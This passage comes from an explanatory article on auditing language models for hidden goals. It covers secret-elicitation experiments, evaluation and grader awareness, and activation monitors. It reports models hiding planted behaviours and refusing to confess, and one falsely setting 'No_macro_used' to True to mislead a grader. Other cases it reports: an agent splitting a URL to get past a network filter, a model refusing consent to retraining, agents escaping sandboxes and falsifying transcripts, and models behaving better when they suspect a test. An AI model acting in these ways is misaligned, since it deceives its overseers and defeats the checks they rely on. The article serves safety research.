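where $\bar a_f$ is the average activation of feature $f$ at the chosen positions and $d_f$ is how often it is active in text generally. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8. A feature with an average activation of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 6.9.

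When the model answered ordinary requests, these methods improved the guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the original model, before it learned the secret, did not help, with one exception. It helped slightly with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already partly decode it. This is good evidence that the methods were detecting the secret itself.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, however, the most successful methods had the model continue either its own reply or the user's next message after someone else had begun it. Each method revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time (guessing the gender would succeed half the time). They did worse on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word, but adapted versions did notably better. Cywiński and colleagues rank this family of methods best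 in all three settings.

Internal methods still outperform reading the exchange alone, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain it. An investigator has a better chance of reading the secret from activations if the model is given a task that requires it, such as giving a hint about it.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

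Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, in which the auditor did not know what kind of behaviour to expect. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods to train each model not to confess. The milder method had it imitate replies that gave nothing away, and the stricter one also penalized confessions.

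The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each figure below is an average over 16 audits of every model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
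| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the replies. Without the helper model, the same three methods did no better than chat. Agents that had plain text completion did not use it in two-thirds of their audits.

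Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The five tools were two kinds of steering, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the milder of two methods. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and the milder method, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with the stricter method.

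Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The results therefore depend partly on the skill of the agent, Haiku 4.5, and a stronger agent might get more from the internal tools. Steering towards honesty was misleading, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

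### When prompting is enough

Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation even though the model does not admit to them. The agent found such behaviours reliably just by chatting, so an internal method could add little. It also identified a strong concern for animal welfare this way in 60 of 64 audits.

Internal methods can help when an investigator doesn't know what to ask about. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of this model, chat alone uncovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by showing features for AI governance and regulation, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But two of the prompting methods that use a helper model each succeeded in 15 audits, so finding this secret didn't require access to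 the model's activations.

No internal tool helped with the model that is kind only to Anthropic's researchers. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this and compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents, and in 14 of 16 when they had used conversations. Both versions of the model had received the milder training against confessing.

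Prompting looks weaker when the secret is the reason for a behaviour or an ability that the model holds back. In the Oxford game, an agent without the training data could find the chocolate by chatting with the model, but it rarely found the motive without a natural language autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

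Neither approach worked well on the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and the stricter method. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points.

### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

A model organism usually gets its secret from a short, narrow round of training, which may change the model in unusually obvious ways. Julian Minder and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing activations before and after such training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent with these comparisons inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A trait that developed gradually over a model's whole training might be spread more widely through its activations and be harder to find.

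Cywiński and colleagues had only 300 conversations in their Taboo training set. They were concerned that such a small set could leave artificial traces in the activations and make internal methods unrealistically effective, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Internal methods still improved the guesses on Taboo, although the extra chat may not have removed every trace.

Individual neurons can also reveal what narrow training has changed. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a specially trained open model with the same neuron in the original. Some of their models had backdoors, which are behaviours triggered by a particular input. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait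 from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The method needs no labelled examples or further training, but it does need the original model, and it is likely to work best when the secret is most of what has changed.

How researchers plant a secret can also affect how well prompting works. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in about 85% of audits when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents. Their overall figure implies a rate of about 31% when they had planted it with conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may produce another such document when asked to continue a text.

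Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided planted secrets in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying open Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political topics. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes gave true ones, so they evidently had some of the knowledge. The researchers scored elicitation methods on 90 questions with more than 1,500 known facts.

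Having the model write the user's next message was one of the best methods on the planted secrets, but here it lowered honesty below that of ordinary answers. The larger Qwen3 model usually completed the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. The method had apparently worked in the earlier experiments because training against disclosure left a gap, which the censored models did not have.

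Other methods did carry over and brought out more true facts: completing text outside the chat format, adding examples of truthful answers to the prompt, and training the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. Across ten answers per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it. None of the honesty training data concerned the censored topics, so the model must have learned these facts earlier. The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method removed all the false answers.

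The simplest method was again among the most effective for detecting false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A linear probe trained on unrelated statements used less computation and did almost as well on the smaller model, but somewhat worse on the larger one. The researchers found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders helped, whereas Cywiński and colleagues had found them useful for uncovering the secrets they planted.

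The objection that planted secrets are unrealistic is therefore mostly a reason to doubt specific success rates, and any method that has worked on only one kind of planted secret. It does less to explain why prompting so often outperforms internal methods, because the traces that Minder's team found should give internal methods an advantage. The hardest models in *AuditBench* also show that planted secrets can be hard to find.

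Censored models are only a partial substitute for natural cases. Their developers deliberately trained them to censor, and Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones they always refused. The hidden information is also public, so the researchers could check the answers against another model's. They would have no such reference for a goal that nobody intended a model to acquire.

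## What have these methods found in frontier models?

Researchers who audit a model with a planted secret can check their findings against the secret. But nobody knows what reasoning a frontier model leaves out, so findings about one need corroboration. Researchers can check whether a second method gives the same answer, whether altering the model's activations changes its behaviour, or whether a suspected cause appears in the training data. Outsiders can rarely repeat this work because developers usually don't share the activations.

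### Recognizing a test

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by putting models in invented scenarios. A model that recognizes such a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness". A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested, and a monitor can count these cases, but a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

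In 2025, Anthropic studied how recognizing tests affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on tests for misaligned behaviour but often remarked that it might be in one. Researchers steered the model away from directions in its activations linked to recognizing tests. It then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, so part of its good behaviour had probably depended on recognizing them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says this work influenced how the company's team now chooses its research.

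The steering experiments showed that recognizing a test could affect a model's behavior, but not how often models recognized a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in sentences. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

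To count such cases, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions for those tokens. They flagged a transcript if at least one description treated the situation as a test. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only identified the format of the task, such as a chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

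The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise level. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself.

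The method also misses test awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response that runs to thousands, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a written remark about testing didn't mention a test.

### Three checks in place of an answer key

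Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should have made it more or less suspicious and checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly. The first check was the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use.

For the second, they steered the model along a direction built by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six, including MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, where the model never mentioned a test. But steering puts the idea of a test into the activations, so the result mainly shows that the autoencoder can detect that idea when it is present. It doesn't show that the model had the idea in the unsteered transcripts.

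Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a formal GPQA question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted help. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. This check doesn't change the activations, so it is better evidence about natural suspicion. But the rewriting also removes the exam format, so measured awareness would drop in a similar way if the grader sometimes mistook a description of the format for awareness.

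The three checks together make it likely that the measure responds to something real. They do not make it a probability. If each description has an independent chance $q$ of being flagged, the share of flagged transcripts is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}.$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, this is about 5%, and with $q$ at 1%, it is about 40%. Sampling more tokens would raise both figures without any change in the model. The figures are therefore useful for comparing evaluations or conditions that researchers measured in the same way. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model put the chance of a test at 20%, or that it suspected a test in exactly 20% of the transcripts.

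A researcher could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the question could lead the model to connect clues it had not connected while responding, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### Explaining odd behaviour

Some of the best-supported findings concern strange behaviour that was easy to observe but had not been explained. While auditing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had detected the mismatch rather than that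 it was planning to deceive.

They then traced the answer with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model drew on this earlier result more strongly than on the tool's. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model meant to hide the conflict.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language that the model was about to use far more often than other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the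 training data contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The autoencoder had led them to evidence that they could check without it, which is about the strongest corroboration available for a model with no planted secret.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a third case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and saw the variable as a way to mislead them. Its written output did not mention a grader.

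A reader of the script could have caught the false statement without an autoencoder, which was needed only to identify the motive. The evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence in the other two cases. The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward shows that an unmentioned reward can influence a Claude model, but that experiment used a different model and a toy task.

### Words that appeared during safety tests

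The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation disposes a model to say, gave similar results in Anthropic's safety tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens listed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's text did not express them. It also listed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations behind these two words sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

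This fits the Sonnet 4.5 steering results. But a model that can no longer represent a scenario as fake may also become worse at understanding it, or may just be unable to write the word, as the outside review of the lens warned. More harmful behaviour after the edit is evidence that the removed representations affected the model's choices. It is weaker evidence of what the unedited model would do in the same situation outside a test.

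Two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave allow a partial check of the words the lens shows. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit its reward model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

### Monitoring a model during training

By 2026, Anthropic was using these tools to monitor training. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes running probes on every transcript during most of post-training to detect signs of dishonesty, cheating, emotions and evaluation awareness. A Claude-based system sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Another Claude model then used an autoencoder to check the concerning transcripts for places where the activations did not match the stated reasoning.

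In one transcript from a separate audit, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the address into pieces, starting with "ht" and "tps://", and rejoined them. The autoencoder described a trick to get past the filter. The command supports that description, since checking a connection doesn't require splitting the address.

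In another case, the user asked for an exhaustive search, and Mythos 5 stopped after one attempt. The descriptions referred to a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Here, the transcript contains no sign that the model believed it was running out of tokens. That belief could explain the early stop, but so could ordinary carelessness.

Anthropic is most cautious about its findings from a conversation in which Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to "weighing sabotage" and cast the company as an adversary. The conversation was already about autonomy and retraining, so the autoencoder could have produced these ideas by association, and Anthropic found no matching behaviour. It warns that such descriptions generally show only that the model associates its situation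 with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

### Playing to the grader

A model in training can also be aware that its work will be graded, and a model that learns to please a grader may behave differently when it thinks there isn't one. Anthropic measured this awareness in coding tasks, using a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one in important ways. Anthropic again sampled 50 tokens per transcript, then had a second grader read the context and decide whether the model had only recognized that a grader would check its work or was considering how to exploit that grader.

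*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the system card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, the model was aware of a grader in 24% of transcripts and exploitatively aware of one in 6%. In low-risk environments, the figures were 3% and 0.5%. The model almost never put this awareness into words. A monitor that read only the chain of thought, looking for references to guidelines that the task didn't contain, flagged far fewer transcripts. In the high-risk environments, all the measures rose during training.

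Probes gave the autoencoder's findings some independent support. Anthropic built them by subtracting the activations for a plain sentence about writing code from those for a sentence saying that a grader would judge the code. Within the high-risk environments, the transcripts flagged by the autoencoder matched the resulting directions more closely than the other transcripts did, so differences between types of task don't fully explain the agreement. Sparse autoencoders failed to measure grader awareness at all. Anthropic suspects that the concept was too complex for their features, or that it interpreted those features inadequately.

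To test cause and effect, researchers used steering to suppress the model's grader awareness. The model became less likely to label small decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. Graders apparently rewarded these habits, so the results fit the idea that the model was performing for the graders. The content of its solutions changed little, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

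Grader awareness may not explain all of the performance, though. Rewriting training prompts to look more like real use also reduced these habits, but lowered measured awareness only modestly. Either something else about the training prompts contributed, or the measure missed some of the awareness.

### When the measures disagree

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 in three ways: with probes, with an autoencoder and by asking the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be a test. The autoencoder score was the share of 300 sampled tokens with test-related descriptions, so one odd description could not flag a whole transcript. All three measures distinguished tests from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probe scores were close to those for real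 use, while the other two measures gave clearly higher scores than for real use.

Anthropic suggests there may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some of the measures are noisy. Either way, a low score on one measure is not enough to show that a model failed to recognize a test.

Steering experiments on Mythos 5 gave mixed results. Anthropic ran the model through 200 scenarios while suppressing three directions related to testing. Suppressing one of them, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, reduced the model's written remarks about testing and increased misbehaviour, such as accepting an authorization that it could not verify. Suppressing the other two had smaller or inconsistent effects. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, also changed the misbehaviour score, sometimes by a comparable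 amount. In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often still noticed the problem in its chain of thought and then went ahead.

The rates have continued to rise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

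Taken literally, this result means that in 43% of the audits the model's choices depended on suspecting a test. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how this awareness changed the behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The objection is serious because a judge that sees awareness next to a decision can easily infer that the awareness caused the decision. In tests by Karvonen's team, current autoencoders almost never correctly identified the causes of ordinary behaviour.

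A behavioural test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. The test used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This is one task from a few days' work, and the line may have acted as a hint to behave well. Still, the result shows that a belief about testing can greatly change what Fable 5.2 does, which the internal readings alone could not establish.

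### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the models' text and actions, not from their activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and its partner Redwood Research had only written records to investigate, about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's mentions activations or interpretability.

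The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry sees the incident as a reason to read activations directly. That would help most if a monitor read them while the agents were working, because recomputing activations later requires the original text. A falsified transcript would produce activations for text the model never read or wrote.

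OpenAI reports that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The incident therefore doesn't prove that reading the text had failed, and reading the activations might not have worked. As Henry notes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The warning appeared in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress.

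### From research tool to monitor

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another reason is that Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. The company also increasingly needs to explain real incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

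Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5. An investigator who can check a false description against a command or a training file loses some time. But an automatic monitor has to act on many transcripts that nobody will examine so closely, and it gives no warning when a description leaves out something important.

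### Training against the readings

A developer with such a monitor might be tempted to penalize a model whenever the monitor detects a bad motive. With $r$ for the reward on the task, $s$ for the monitor's score and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, training would maximize

$$r-\lambda s.$$

The model can lower $s$ by losing the motive or by representing it in a form that the monitor doesn't detect. The formula rewards both equally, and the monitor gives the same low score in either case. In Baker's experiment, a similar penalty on the chain of thought taught the models to hide the motive.

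Activations may be harder to disguise than text, because a model that acts on a motive has to represent it somehow. But a linear probe measures only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and training could move the information elsewhere. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that its probes revealed in Mythos 5 but never used the probe scores as a direct training signal. This creates much less pressure to evade the probes than a penalty on every attempt would. Some pressure remains, because developers who keep adjusting the training until the probes stop flagging problems are also selecting for models that the probes fail to flag.

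Training a model can change its Jacobian lens readings even when the training doesn't use them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without an interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations behind those words largely undid the improvement, so in this case they affected the model's behaviour. But the training targeted only what the model would say, so training a model to give reassuring accounts of itself might also make reassuring words appear in the lens. A developer would have to remove the representations behind them to find out whether they influenced what the model did.
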